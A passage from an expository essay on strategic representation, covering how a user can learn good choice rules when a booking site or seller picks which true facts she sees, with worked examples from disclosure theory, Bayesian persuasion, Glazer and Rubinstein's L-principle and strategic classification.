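# Learning to choose well when someone else selects which true facts you see

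## Choosing on the basis of true but selected information

A traveller looking for a hotel on a booking site sees a few photographs of each one. The photographs are genuine, but the site chooses them from a larger set. Because the site earns money when she books, it has a reason to pick photographs that lead to bookings, whether or not she will be happy with the room. Strategic representation is the study of how someone can learn to choose well when a better-informed party with a stake in her choice selects which true facts she sees. *Strategic Representation* (Nair, Ghalme and colleagues, 2022) named the problem and treated it as a machine learning problem, drawing on an older economic literature about persuasion and disclosure.

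Booking sites make such selections by machine. Expedia Partner Solutions' *Room with a View* described a system under development to choose "the most alluring hotel photos". Expedia's affiliate network then held about 10 million pictures of 300,000 hotels, or about 33 per hotel. Airbnb has such a system in service, described in *OptiCover* (Guy, Uguroglu and colleagues, 2026). Tens of millions of times a day, it replaces the host's cover photo with the one it predicts will draw the most clicks. A filter first discards photos that might mislead, checking that each one shows the property, matches the listing and depicts what the guest will find there. The filter does not check what a guest would have learned from the other photos.

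Such selection can increase sales, but the increase is hard to interpret. In a six-week trial, Airbnb's software raised the number of visitors who booked by 0.35% (95% interval 0.01% to 0.69%) among those who had filtered their search for a feature such as a pool. That may well reflect better matching, since someone who asks for a pool probably wants to see it. But Guy and colleagues measured clicks and bookings, which don't show whether the software helped guests choose well or just persuaded them to book. The effect on a single listing looks larger. *Estimating and Exploiting the Impact of Photo Layout*, a modelling study of Airbnb, predicts 11.0% more bookings on average for a listing that alone adopts the best choice and order of pictures. Much of that gain would presumably be bookings taken from other listings.

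### Hiding is not lying

The traveller is the *user*, who accepts or rejects each item and wants to accept only the worthwhile ones. The booking site is the *system*, which has more information than she does, selects what she sees, and is designed to maximise the number of items she accepts. An *item* is a set of *attributes*, such as a hotel with a balcony, a pool and a sea view. Attributes can also be drawbacks, such as "nightclub next door". Whether an item is worthwhile depends on the whole set, and the value of one attribute can depend on another. For example, a balcony may be worth little without the sea view.

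A *representation* is the part of an item's true attributes that the system shows the user. The system can omit attributes but not invent them, and it must show at least k1 and at most k2. Nair and colleagues treat these limits as fixed by outside circumstances, such as screen size or how much a person can take in. If a hotel has more than k2 attributes, the system has to omit some, so omission is not in itself a sign of bad faith. The user's *choice function* is the rule, fixed in advance, that determines which representations she accepts.

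Economists also distinguish hiding from lying. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, contrast Crawford and Sobel's 1982 model, in which the informed party can send any message regardless of what it knows, with the 1981 models of Grossman and Milgrom, in which it must tell the truth but can leave some of it out. If the site can hide facts but not lie, a hotel that shows a pool has one, and the user can build a rule on that. She might not be able to if the site could lie, because any hotel could then carry the word "pool".

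Nair and colleagues rule out lying because of legal obligations, consumer expectations and their guess that a site that distorts its items would not prosper for long. This is an idealisation, since a genuine photograph of a landmark down the road can still mislead. When Guy and colleagues removed their main filter, most of the unsuitable pictures that got through were of roughly this kind. A model whose attributes are plain facts, either present or absent, leaves out such deception.

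### Why this is not ordinary missing data

Statisticians have a well-developed theory of missing data, which is a natural one to try here. *Missing data in ecology* (Dumelle, Trangucci and colleagues, 2025) explains the theory with a survey of American wetlands in which some sites might lack a vegetation quality score. The gaps may be unrelated to any of the values. They may depend only on things the surveyors recorded, such as whether a site is wooded. Or they may depend on the missing scores themselves, for example if the worst sites went unscored more often, and in that case the analyst has to model the gaps and the scores together.

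Even in that hardest case, the analyst's method for handling the gaps in the wetlands data does not affect what caused them, whereas on the booking site the traveller's rule affects what the site leaves out. Suppose she accepts any hotel that shows a pool. The site then shows the pool wherever there is one, and leaves out the nightclub next door. After some bad nights she changes her rule and accepts only hotels that show "quiet street". The site now shows quiet streets wherever they exist and may stop showing pools, although no hotel has changed. Her records of what the site left out under the old rule are therefore a poor guide to what it will leave out under the new one. Nair and colleagues point out that a decision about how to treat missing attributes is part of the user's rule, and so helps to determine which attributes go missing. Krishnaswamy, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Classification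 with Strategically Withheld Data*, had already called the corresponding problem with applicants who drop bad test scores "a missing data problem with a twist".

Marking each attribute as present, absent or unknown doesn't help the user either. A representation lists only attributes that the item has, so she can never mark one as absent. Suppose one hotel has a pool and a balcony, and another has a pool, a balcony and a nightclub. If the site shows "pool, balcony" for both, she cannot tell them apart however she interprets the list, and can only change which attributes the site benefits from showing.

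### Who commits first

How much the user can infer from an omission depends on which side commits to a rule first. *Commitment* means choosing a rule before the other side acts and keeping to it, even when breaking it would bring a better result.

If neither side commits to a strategy in advance, the informed side shows what suits it and the other side interprets what it sees. Economists then look for an equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side would gain by changing alone. *Communicating with Anecdotes* (Haghtalab, Immorlica and colleagues, 2022) analyses such a game. A sender holds many true but noisy reports about the state of the world and passes on exactly one. Both sender and receiver want the receiver's action to fit the facts, but their ideal actions differ by a fixed amount. A sender with plenty of reports passes on one near the extreme, even though she very probably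 holds another that would reveal the truth almost exactly. The receiver expects this and corrects for it, so on average the slant does not mislead her. The receiver still loses, because extreme reports are a less precise guide even after the correction. If the sender can commit to a way of picking reports, as a newspaper with a reputation might, she generally picks the most representative one.

Commitment by the informed side is not always so benign. Kamenica and Gentzkow analysed it in the theory they introduced, Bayesian persuasion. In their example, a prosecutor wants convictions and a judge wants just verdicts, and both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses an investigation, the judge knows which one he chose, and he must by law report the result in full. Out of 100 defendants, his best investigation incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are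 innocent. An incriminated defendant is therefore as likely to be guilty as innocent, and the judge convicts because the model settles ties in the prosecutor's favour. The prosecutor gets 60 convictions, compared with 30 from an investigation that revealed everything and none without an investigation. The judge understands all of this but gains nothing from the investigation, since she reaches 70 just verdicts in 100, as many as if she had acquitted everyone without one.

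The prosecutor's commitment means that the receiver knows which test the sender ran, learns every result, and can trust the results to be genuine. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli and Stewart, 2025) keeps only the last of these assumptions. The sender privately runs a random number of tests and shows whichever true results she likes. Under fairly general conditions, there is still an equilibrium in which she does as well as with full commitment. The receiver discounts a favourable result because it may be the best of many, and the sender allows for this by designing tests whose favourable results are stronger evidence to begin with. The result does not carry over directly to a booking site with a fixed stock of photographs, because the site cannot design its evidence in this way. It does suggest that being unable to commit does not necessarily weaken a sender who can hide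 information.

In strategic representation, the user commits first and the system responds. This reverses the roles in strategic classification, where an institution commits to a rule and applicants adapt to it. Game theorists call this a leadership or Stackelberg game. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) defines it as a game in which the leader commits to a strategy and the follower, fully informed of it, chooses a *best response*. The system's best response to a known choice function is to show a representation the user will accept whenever the item contains one. The user can therefore learn from what the system omits. If the site knows she accepts any hotel that shows a quiet street, it will show one whenever it can, so she can infer that a hotel that doesn't show a quiet street doesn't have one. Nair and colleagues have in mind a system that adapts fast and a user whose habits change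 slowly, so the system can infer her rule from her choices without being told it.

The ability to commit cannot hurt the party that has it, because that party can always commit to what it would have done anyway (Hancart 2025, *The (No) Value of Commitment*). It can also help. In one of Hancart's examples, a decision-maker promises to treat people who disclose an unfavourable fact better than she would like to once she has seen it. The promise leads them to disclose what they would otherwise have kept quiet, which leaves her better off overall. Yet in a family of disclosure models, the decision-maker gains nothing from committing. Haghtalab and colleagues observe that in several of the leading models in this family, the sender's only aim is to persuade, whatever the facts. A site whose aim is to get every hotel booked fits that description.

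The decision-makers in those models know how common each kind of item is, but a user who has only her past experience to go on does not. Commitment helps her in a different way, by determining how the system will respond to each rule she might adopt. She can then work out how each rule would have performed on items she already knows.

### Learning from labelled examples

The user in *Strategic Representation* starts with a *sample*, such as the hotels she has stayed in, with the full set of attributes for each and a label for whether it was worthwhile. She also needs a class of rules she is willing to consider. The standard method, *empirical risk minimisation*, is to pick the rule in the class that makes the fewest mistakes on the sample and use it on future items. This makes sense only if the sample resembles those items. Nair and colleagues assume that both are drawn at random from the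 same source, which is a strong assumption when the user learns the full attributes only of hotels she chose to book.

The more rules a user considers, the more past stays she needs to make a perfect fit by luck unlikely. Suppose there are 20 possible attributes and, as an extreme case, a coin toss decided whether each past stay was good, so there is nothing to learn. After ten stays, any given rule matches all ten labels by luck with probability 1 in 1,024. If she considers only the 20 rules of the form "accept if the hotel has this one attribute", on average about 0.02 of them will fit perfectly, so a perfect fit would be a surprise. If she considers every rule of the form "accept if the hotel has at least one attribute on my list", there are just over a million possible lists, and on average about a thousand of these rules will fit perfectly. She would pick one of them and have learned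 nothing about which hotels are good. With 30 stays instead of ten, the expected number of perfect fits among the million rules falls to about 0.001.

The number of rules in a class is a crude measure of its capacity, since many of them agree on every hotel in the sample. Learning theorists usually use the VC dimension (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis), the largest number of examples that the rules in the class can label in every possible way. It is 4 for the single-attribute rules and 20 for the lists. The higher the capacity, the more examples a user needs before she can rely on a good score on her sample.

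A class can also be too limited. If she likes balconies only when they come with a sea view, no single-attribute rule expresses her taste, and more data will not fix this. The *approximation error* is the error of the best rule in the class, which remains even with unlimited data. The *estimation error* is the additional error from learning on a finite sample. Enlarging the class cannot increase approximation error and may reduce it, but it tends to increase estimation error.

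All of this is textbook learning theory, but selection changes how the user must count a rule's mistakes. Suppose she labelled a past hotel with a pool, a balcony and a nightclub as not worthwhile. The rule "accept if there is a pool and no nightclub" correctly rejects this hotel when she applies it to the full description, but accepts it in use, because the site shows the pool and the balcony and leaves out the nightclub. To score a rule accurately, she has to apply it to what the system would have shown her had she been using that rule. The inputs therefore depend on the rule, and she cannot search for the best rule as if they stayed fixed.

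## 1981 to 2006: decision-makers who know the odds and distrust what is missing

Economists began with a simpler case than the traveller's, in which a seller can prove everything about his product and the buyer has to decide what to infer when he doesn't. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, both concluded that a seller who can hide facts but not lie will reveal them all, provided the buyer thinks hard enough about why the seller might withhold something.

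Suppose a product comes in five equally likely grades, worth 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 to the buyer. The seller knows the grade and can either prove it, at no cost, or say nothing. The buyer pays whatever she expects the product to be worth. If every seller stayed silent, she would pay 3, the average of all five grades, so sellers with grades 4 and 5 would do better to prove them. Only grades 1, 2 and 3 would then stay silent. The buyer would pay silent sellers 2, so sellers with grade 3 would prove their grade too. The price for silent sellers would then fall to 1.5, and sellers with grade 2 would do the same. Only grade 1 would remain, so the buyer would infer that a silent seller has grade 1. Economists call this process unravelling.

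The stages make the story easy to follow, but the proof doesn't need them. A seller can always prove his true grade, so in equilibrium no seller gets less than his product is worth. A buyer who understands how sellers behave pays, on average, what products are worth. If no seller gets less than the true value and the average price equals the average value, no seller can get more, so every price equals the true value.

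Vague statements don't help the seller. Grossman imagines boxes that hold up to 100 apples and a seller who says his box contains "at least six". The buyer should conclude that it contains exactly six, because a seller with seven apples would have said "at least seven". She assumes the worst that is consistent with what the seller has told her, which Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism".

This buyer hardly uses the odds. If nine products in ten were grade 5, sellers would start disclosing their grades in a different order, but the buyer would still end up inferring that a silent seller has grade 1. Grossman stresses that the buyer also needs no past experience of the seller. She does need to know which grades are possible, how they rank and what the seller wants.

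### What full disclosure depends on

The seller must be able to prove his facts, as a jeweller can prove the weight of a diamond. Grossman's example of a claim no seller can prove is that a product will "make the buyer happy".

Proof must also be free or nearly free. Suppose a certificate of quality costs as much as 1.1 grades are worth. A seller who proved grade 2 would keep only 0.9. Even the most suspicious buyer would pay him 1 if he stayed silent, so he does. Grossman acknowledges that the result fails when disclosure is costly, and suggests that sellers can then offer warranties instead. A seller who promises to cover the whole loss if the product breaks down doesn't need to prove its reliability, and the buyer can treat any smaller promise as a bad sign. Grossman finds it surprising that sellers don't offer warranties more often.

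The buyer must also know that the seller has the facts. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a seller whose product tests are sometimes inconclusive. He announces good results and stays silent about bad ones, which the buyer can't tell apart from inconclusive ones. Suppose that half of all sellers, whatever their grade, have no proof to offer. Those with proof of grade 3 or above show it, and those with proof of grade 1 or 2 stay silent, as do the sellers without proof. The buyer then pays a silent seller about 2.6, which is too much for the two worst grades, even though she reasons perfectly.

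Finally, the buyer has to notice that something is missing. Milgrom points out that in his model she can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". A traveller looking at hotel photographs can't do that. If it never occurs to her that the site might have information about noise at night, she will infer nothing when it doesn't mention noise.

Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a limited number of observations. In the equilibrium he describes, the seller reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one she has seen. With this limit, scepticism no longer gets her the whole truth. Suppose a booking site can show three of a hotel's ten guest scores and shows 9, 8 and 8. The traveller isn't fooled, because she infers that the other seven are 8 or lower, but she doesn't know whether they are 7s or 2s.

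### Naive buyers and rival sellers

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that competition between informed parties can sometimes make up for a buyer's lack of scepticism. A sophisticated buyer who knows which facts matter and what the parties want may not need competition, since a single seller already tells her everything. Competition is not generally enough for a buyer who is unsophisticated or poorly informed, but it can help her if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. As Gentzkow and Kamenica put the condition, the truth comes out if some party wants it known, whatever it is.

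The five-grade example shows why opposing interests among informed people matter more than how many of them there are. A naive buyer who always takes silence to mean grade 3 will overpay for grades 1 and 2, because the seller hides them and proves only grades 4 and 5. Adding ten more people who want a high price would not change this, but adding one rival who has the same proof and wants a low price would expose grades 1 and 2. Nobody has a reason to prove grade 3, but the buyer already assumes it when nobody offers proof, so she judges all five grades correctly without becoming more sceptical.

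When the evidence comes in many pieces and no single piece settles the matter, two opposed parties can still mislead a naive audience. *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (Cao and Sun, 2026) gives an example in which one observation in five has the value 9 and the rest have the value 4, so the true average is 5. Two advocates each hold a large pool of these observations. One wants the audience's estimate to be high, and the other wants it to be low. The audience averages what it sees. If each advocate can fill half the display with observations of its choice, the audience sees equal numbers of 9s and 4s and estimates 6.5. Suppose instead that every observation has its own slot, which stays empty if the advocate withholds it. The first advocate then fills a fifth of its slots with 9s, the second fills four-fifths of its slots with 4s, and the audience correctly estimates 5.

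The difference is whether an advocate that hides one fact can use the space to show another. A booking site can replace a picture of the nightclub with one of the pool. It is also the only advocate on the page, so it has no rival there with a reason to reveal the nightclub.

### Fixing in advance what will count as persuasive

If the traveller can rely on neither rivals nor complete disclosure, she needs a rule for judging a few favourable facts that someone else has picked. Glazer and Rubinstein (2006) look for the best such rule in *A study in the pragmatics of persuasion*. Their first example is an election with ten voters. Someone who knows how all ten plan to vote tells a friend that three of them support candidate A. In casual conversation, the friend will probably take the three as typical and expect A to win. But if he is trying to persuade her that A will win, the three names are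 weak evidence, because he could have found three supporters even if A were losing.

Their model has a speaker, who corresponds to the system, and a listener, who corresponds to the user. The world is in one of a set of states, and the listener knows the probability p(x) of each state x. She should accept the speaker's request in some states, the set A, and reject it in the rest, the set R. Only the speaker knows the true state. That state determines which statements are available to him, and he makes exactly one of them. A statement can combine several facts or be silence. It proves only that the true state is one in which that statement is available.

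The listener first commits to a *persuasion rule*, a choice function that can also leave a decision to chance by giving each statement a probability of acceptance. The speaker's best response in state x is the available statement with the highest probability of acceptance, a(x). The listener then errs with probability 1 − a(x) if she should accept and a(x) if she should reject. The best rule minimises the average of these error probabilities, weighted by p(x). Only her interests count, and a wrong acceptance is as bad as a wrong rejection, although the analysis works just as well if some mistakes are worse than others.

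### The L-principle

Glazer and Rubinstein have a simple way of counting unavoidable mistakes. It comes from their earlier model. *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (2004) used the idea to find the best rule by linear programming. A state x in which the listener ought to accept and a set T of states in which she ought to reject form an *L* if every statement available as evidence in x is also available in at least one state in T. The L-principle is that, under any persuasion rule, the chances of a mistake in x and in the states of T add up to at least 1.

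The proof starts with the statement most likely to get the speaker accepted in x. It succeeds with probability a(x), so the chance of a mistake in x is 1 − a(x). Because the pair is an L, the same statement is available in some state t in T, so the speaker can get himself accepted there with probability at least a(x). Every acceptance in t is a mistake, so the chances of a mistake in x and in t add up to at least 1. If the listener never randomizes, she must therefore reject the speaker in x or accept him in at least one state in T.

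### Two facts out of five

Glazer and Rubinstein apply this to a speaker who claims that most of the facts are on his side. Each of five independent facts is favourable with probability 1/2, which gives 32 equally likely states. The listener wants to accept if at least three facts are favourable, which is true in 16 states. For the traveller, the facts might be a pool, a gym, a sauna, a sea view and a quiet street, and she wants a hotel with at least three of them. If the site could show three features, she could insist on seeing three and never go wrong. Suppose instead that it can show only two.

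She might accept any hotel that shows two features. She then accepts every good hotel, but also all ten kinds of hotel that have exactly two features, so she errs in 10/32 of cases. Of the 32 kinds of hotel, 26 can show two features and 16 of those are good, so a hotel that shows two has about a 62% chance of being good. If she took what she sees at face value, she would be badly overconfident and put that chance at 7/8. That would be the chance of the hotel having at least one of the other three features if someone had picked the two without regard to whether the hotel had them. If she assumed the worst about everything she can't see, she would reject every hotel and err more often, in 16/32 of cases.

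If the features are numbered 1 to 5, she can do better by accepting only neighbouring pairs: 1 and 2, 2 and 3, 3 and 4, or 4 and 5. She then wrongly accepts only the four kinds of hotel that have one of these pairs and no other features. She also wrongly rejects the hotel with features 1, 3 and 5, which is good but has no neighbouring pair to show. In total, she is wrong about 5 of the 32 possible kinds of hotel.

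The best rule sorts the features into two groups, {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5}, and accepts a hotel when the two features shown are from the same group. A pool and a sauna are enough, as are a sea view and a quiet street, but a pool and a sea view are not. Any hotel with three or more features must have two in the same group, so she rejects no good hotel. Only four pairs lie within a group, so she accepts four kinds of bad hotel and errs in 4/32 of cases.

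| The traveller accepts | Bad kinds accepted | Good kinds rejected | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| no hotel | 0 | 16 | 16/32 |
| any two features | 10 | 0 | 10/32 |
| two neighbouring features | 4 | 1 | 5/32 |
| two features from the same group | 4 | 0 | 4/32 |

All five features are equally valuable and equally common, yet only some pairs persuade her. The restriction works because a hotel with three features has three possible pairs, while a hotel with two features has only one. Shortening the list of acceptable pairs therefore excludes bad hotels much faster than good ones. Under the grouping rule, 80% of the hotels she accepts are good.

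The L-principle shows that no rule does better. Anything the site can show about a hotel with exactly features 1, 2 and 3, it could also show about a hotel with only 1 and 2, only 1 and 3, or only 2 and 3. The good hotel and the three bad ones form an L, so she must make at least one mistake among the four. Each of the ten kinds of hotel with exactly three features gives such an L. Each two-feature hotel belongs to three of the ten, because it lacks three features, any of which could be added. If she rejects g three-feature hotels and accepts b two-feature hotels, adding up the ten conditions gives g + 3b ≥ 10. If g + b were 3 or less, g + 3b could be at most 9, so she makes at least four mistakes. Glazer and Rubinstein (2000), in *Debates and Decisions*, had already proved by a different route that four is the minimum and that only the grouping rule achieves it, apart from renumbering the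 facts.

That earlier work also looked at giving one of the two arguments to a second, opposed speaker. If the two speak at the same time, the best rule leads to the equivalent of five mistakes, one more than with a single speaker. The best arrangement has one speaker reply to the other. Adding a rival can therefore leave the listener worse off if the rival uses up one of the arguments and neither side can answer the other.

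People seem to find some facts more persuasive than others that are equally informative. Glazer and Rubinstein asked students in Tel Aviv how best to answer an opponent in a debate about education in capital cities. When the opponent cited Bangkok, half of 38 students chose Manila over Mexico City, Cairo or Brussels as the reply. When the opponent cited Amsterdam, 78% of 62 students chose Brussels. These small, informal surveys are evidence against the idea that people simply count arguments, but they don't show that people use anything close to the best rule.

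### Why it doesn't help to be unpredictable

The counting argument relied on mistakes coming in whole numbers. If the listener could accept some pairs half the time, the L-principle alone would allow an average as low as 10/3 mistakes instead of four. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that she never gains from leaving her decision to chance, so the minimum is still four.

If a listener's rule accepts some statements with probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, she can remove all these probabilities without adding to her mistakes. Suppose the lowest is 0.3. How she should change it depends on the states in which 0.3 is the best the speaker can get. If the good states among these are at least as likely as the bad ones, she loses nothing by raising 0.3 to the next probability in her rule, or to 1 if there is none. If the bad states are more likely, she gains by lowering it to 0. Speakers in all other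 states get what they got before, and the rule has one fewer in-between probability, so she can repeat the step until none remain.

Checking at random does help the listener in the 2004 model, where the speaker makes a claim about two aspects of the case and she can check only one. If he knew which one she would check, he could safely lie about the other. When she chooses at random, he risks being caught whichever one he lies about. In the 2006 model he has to prove whatever he states, so there are no lies to deter.

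### One score out of two

Facts can also come in degrees. In another of Glazer and Rubinstein's examples, a speaker has performed two tasks and wants to show that he did better than average overall. His score on each task is the share of the population that did worse, so it is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The two scores are independent. The listener wants to accept his claim if the scores add up to at least 1, but he can show her only one.

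Under the literal test, she accepts a speaker if the score he shows is above 1/2. She never rejects a speaker who deserves to be accepted, but she accepts everyone who did well on one task and very badly on the other, so she errs in 1/4 of cases. If she raises the threshold to t, she wrongly accepts (1 − t)² of speakers and wrongly rejects (2t − 1)²/2. The total error is smallest at t = 2/3, where she wrongly accepts 1/9 and wrongly rejects 1/18, for a total of 1/6.

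This shows only that 2/3 is the best threshold, and a more elaborate rule might still do better. The L-principle rules that out. If the two scores are plotted on a square, the speakers whose scores are both below 2/3 but add up to at least 1 form a triangle with an area of 1/18. Moving any point in this triangle 1/3 to the left or 1/3 down gives a speaker the listener should reject. The move left keeps the second score the same and the move down keeps the first, so the three points form an L. Across the three triangles that such points trace out, the listener's mistakes must total at least 1/18. Two more sets of three triangles, none of which overlap, raise the minimum to 1/6.

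Sometimes the listener does best to ignore most of what the speaker could show. Suppose he can reveal only one of three independent values between 0 and 1, and she wants to know whether at least two of them exceed 1/2. If she is persuaded by any value above 1/2, she errs whenever exactly one value is that high, which happens 3/8 of the time. If she announces that only the first value counts, her error falls to 1/4, and no rule does better. Under this rule, she treats a first value of 0.6 the same as one of 0.9.

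### Rules the listener would keep anyway

So far the listener has fixed her rule and stuck to it. Glazer and Rubinstein also asked whether she would want to break it after hearing the speaker's statement. In the hotel example she would not. Suppose she has announced the grouping rule and the site shows her a pool and a sea view. The site would have shown a matching pair if the hotel had one, so the hotel has only those two features, and she is right to reject it. If the site shows a pool and a gym, the hotel could be of one bad kind or of at least two good kinds that have no other matching pair to show, so she is right to accept it.

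Glazer and Rubinstein describe a television producer who wants a guest with firm views, whichever way they lean. Of all candidates, 20% are hawks, 20% are doves, 30% are pretenders who can pass for either, and 30% are ignoramuses who can only stay silent. If the producer hears "dove" and only rules out those who couldn't have said it, pretenders (30% of all candidates) still outnumber doves (20%), so she rejects the candidate. The same reasoning leads her to reject everyone, which is a mistake in 40% of cases. If she commits to inviting anyone who states a view, she errs only with the pretenders, in 30% of cases.

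Whether she would keep to this rule depends on what the pretenders claim. If they all claimed to be doves, most self-declared doves would be pretenders, and she would want to turn self-declared doves away. If the pretenders split evenly between the two claims, a self-declared dove would be genuine with probability 4/7, and she would be happy to invite him. The pretenders are invited whichever claim they make, so they are willing to split evenly. Any other split also works as long as no more than two-thirds of them make the same claim.

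Glazer and Rubinstein prove that the speaker always has such a strategy if the number of states is finite, so in that case no optimal rule needs a promise to support it. They imagine people who want to cross a river, some of them welcome on the other side and some not. Each person can use only certain bridges, and the authorities choose which bridges to open. The bridges stand for statements, and the open ones are the statements that the listener accepts. Suppose that more unwelcome than welcome people are using some open bridge. If some of the unwelcome can switch to an open bridge with a surplus of welcome people, they can do so without changing who crosses. If they can't, the authorities would do better to close the bridge, along with any others to which its unwelcome users could move, so the original choice of bridges was not the best one. Under the best choice, people can therefore spread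 themselves so that every open bridge has at least as many welcome people as unwelcome ones. A similar argument covers the closed bridges.

The result shows that the listener *can* do as well without commitment, but it doesn't guarantee that she will, because nothing compels the pretenders to split in a way that suits her. Glazer and Rubinstein note that the result is unusual, because in most problems where one party commits first, that party later wants to break its word. They knew of no general principle that explained the exception.

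The result can fail when the listener has three possible responses, as an employer might. Suppose that 40% of applicants suit a senior post and have no certificate, while 60% suit a junior post and have a certificate, which they can hide. Every applicant prefers the senior post to the junior one, and either to nothing. The employer gains 1 for a correct placement, loses 1 for a wrong one, and gets 0 for making no offer. Her best rule is to give the junior post to applicants who show a certificate and nothing to the rest. Junior applicants then show their certificates, and she averages 0.6. But any applicant without a certificate must then suit the senior post, so the employer would want to offer it to him. If junior applicants expected this, they would hide their certificates. Unless she can commit in advance to rejecting applicants she knows suit the senior post, she averages only 0.2.

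Sher (2011), in *Credibility and determinism in a game of persuasion*, traced the difference to the shape of the listener's preferences rather than the number of responses itself. Commitment and randomisation do not help her if her payoff is a concave function of the speaker's, which roughly means that it can rise and then fall as he does better, but not fall and then rise. With only two responses the condition always holds, because any two points lie on a straight line. It fails for the employer when she faces someone suited to the senior post, because her payoff falls from 0 with no offer to −1 with the junior post, then rises to 1 with the senior post.

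### Proving that something is absent

In this model, a speaker who can prove a statement when it is true can't necessarily disprove it when it is false. Glazer and Rubinstein point out that the problem would be different if each state were described by a list of yes-or-no entries, one for each possible statement, and the speaker could reveal any entry, because he could then also reveal a "no".

The difference matters whenever the listener cares about drawbacks. Suppose the traveller wants a hotel with a pool and no nightclub next door. Out of 100 hotels, 30 have a pool and no nightclub, 10 have a pool and a nightclub, and 60 have no pool. Because the site can leave out the nightclub, the 30 good hotels and the 10 with a nightclub form an L, and she must misjudge one of the two groups. Her best rule is to accept every hotel with a pool, which gives the wrong answer for 10 of the 100 hotels.

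If good hotels could also prove that there is no nightclub next door, the traveller could insist on seeing that proof together with the pool and make no mistakes. An attribute such as "quiet street" serves much the same purpose, because a hotel can show it and it rules out a nightclub next door. How well she can protect herself therefore depends partly on which attributes the site records.

### What the listener has to know

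Glazer and Rubinstein prove that, for a finite set of states, the L-principle gives the listener's best rule as well as a lower limit on mistakes. She first chooses which states to get wrong, picking the set with the lowest total probability that includes at least one state from every L. She then accepts a statement if it could come from some good state she has decided to get right, and if she has decided to get wrong every bad state that could produce it.

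To do this, the traveller needs to know the probabilities. Grossman's buyer didn't, because the seller could prove everything, so assuming the worst about whatever he left out did her no harm. When the site can show only part of the truth, assuming the worst means rejecting some good hotels, and the traveller has to weigh that mistake against accepting bad ones. If 10 hotels in 100 had a pool and no nightclub and 30 had both, her best rule would change from accepting every hotel shown to have a pool to accepting none of them.

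The list of probabilities also grows quickly as features are added. Five features make 32 kinds of hotel, but 20 make more than a million, and she would have to know how common each kind is and whether she would enjoy it. Glazer and Rubinstein assume their listener starts with this knowledge. A traveller who has stayed in forty hotels has seen at most forty of the million kinds.

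## 2016 to 2021: learning from data when applicants can withhold features

The traveller who has stayed in forty hotels has examples instead of probabilities, and machine learning usually starts from examples too. A *classifier* is a rule, learned from examples, that sorts new cases into accept and reject. In *Strategic Classification*, Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) asked how an institution should learn such a rule when the people it judges know the rule and adapt to it. Their example is a school that considers how many books a child's family owns, because children from homes with many books tend to do well. Parents who know this can fill the attic with books that nobody reads.

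In their model, the institution publishes a classifier f, with f(x) = 1 if it accepts an applicant with *features* x and f(x) = −1 if it rejects her. Features are the recorded facts about an applicant, such as the number of books. She can change them from x to y at a cost c(x, y), which both sides know. Her best response is

Δ(x) = argmax over y of [f(y) − c(x, y)],

the description that leaves her best off after costs. Moving from rejection to acceptance is worth 2 to her, because the outcome rises from −1 to 1. An applicant whom the classifier already accepts therefore changes nothing. Anyone else finds the cheapest change that would get her in, and makes it if it costs less than 2.

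Suppose a book costs 0.04 on this scale, so a family will buy up to 49 books to get a child into the school. The school wants children whose homes originally had at least 101 books. If it asks for 101, every family that starts with 52 or more will get in. If it asks for 150, only families that start with 101 or more will get in, so the school admits exactly the children it wants. But a family that starts with 101 books then has to buy 49 more that it has no use for.

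Like the traveller, a school that learns its rule from past records should score each possible rule by f(Δ(x)), the verdict after applicants have responded, rather than f(x). In the conference tutorial *Strategic ML*, Rosenfeld (2024) calls this a minor change with major implications.

Hardt and colleagues found an efficient way to do it for a family of costs they call separable. In the simplest case, every description has a score. Moving to a higher-scoring description costs an applicant the difference in scores, and moving to a lower-scoring one is free. Descriptions with the same score are interchangeable, so the institution can choose only a minimum score. The algorithm picks the minimum that would have led to the fewest mistakes on the sample, given that applicants will accept a cost of almost 2 to reach it. This rule is easy to learn, but even the best minimum is of little use if suitable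 applicants are no more common at high scores than at low ones. For costs in general, Hardt and colleagues proved that finding a nearly optimal classifier is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP.

Hardt and colleagues also tested their algorithm on 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian recommendation site, half of them spam. It beat a standard classifier even when spammers could change only a little and the algorithm had the wrong cost function. But the spammers' responses were simulated, and the researchers called their cost figures "rather arbitrary". Nine years later, Rosenfeld still described experiments in the field as semi-synthetic.

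### Applicants who can only withhold

When applicants can only withhold facts, nobody has to guess the cost of changing an application, because omitting a true fact costs nothing and inventing one is impossible. Zhang and Conitzer (2021), in *Incentive-Aware PAC Learning*, point out that when the only outcomes are acceptance and rejection, a cost matters only because it determines whether a change is worth making. The cost function can therefore be replaced by a list that shows, for each true description, which others an applicant could present instead.

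Krishnaswamy and colleagues apply this to American college applicants, who can take the SAT, the ACT or both. The college decides, like the traveller, and the applicant chooses what the college sees, like the booking site, but the applicant has room to show everything. An applicant who has taken both tests can leave out one score, and the college can't distinguish her from someone who took only one. *Strategic Disclosure of Test Scores* (2023) examined applications to 50 major US colleges for entry in 2021, when many colleges had made scores optional, and found that applicants disclosed high scores and withheld low ones.

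If everyone took both tests, the college could reject anyone who didn't report both scores, and withholding would stop. It can't do that when some applicants have only one score, just as Grossman's buyer couldn't assume the worst about a silent seller who might have no proof.

Suppose each score is either high or low, and the eight combinations below are equally common. The percentages are those of Krishnaswamy and colleagues.

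| Scores the applicant has | Chance she is suited | Best rule if everyone reports everything | Best rule if applicants can withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| high SAT, high ACT | 90% | accept | accept |
| high SAT, low ACT | 70% | accept | accept |
| high SAT only | 60% | accept | accept |
| high ACT only | 60% | accept | reject |
| low SAT, high ACT | 30% | reject | reject |
| low SAT only | 20% | reject | reject |
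| low ACT only | 20% | reject | reject |
| low SAT, low ACT | 10% | reject | reject |

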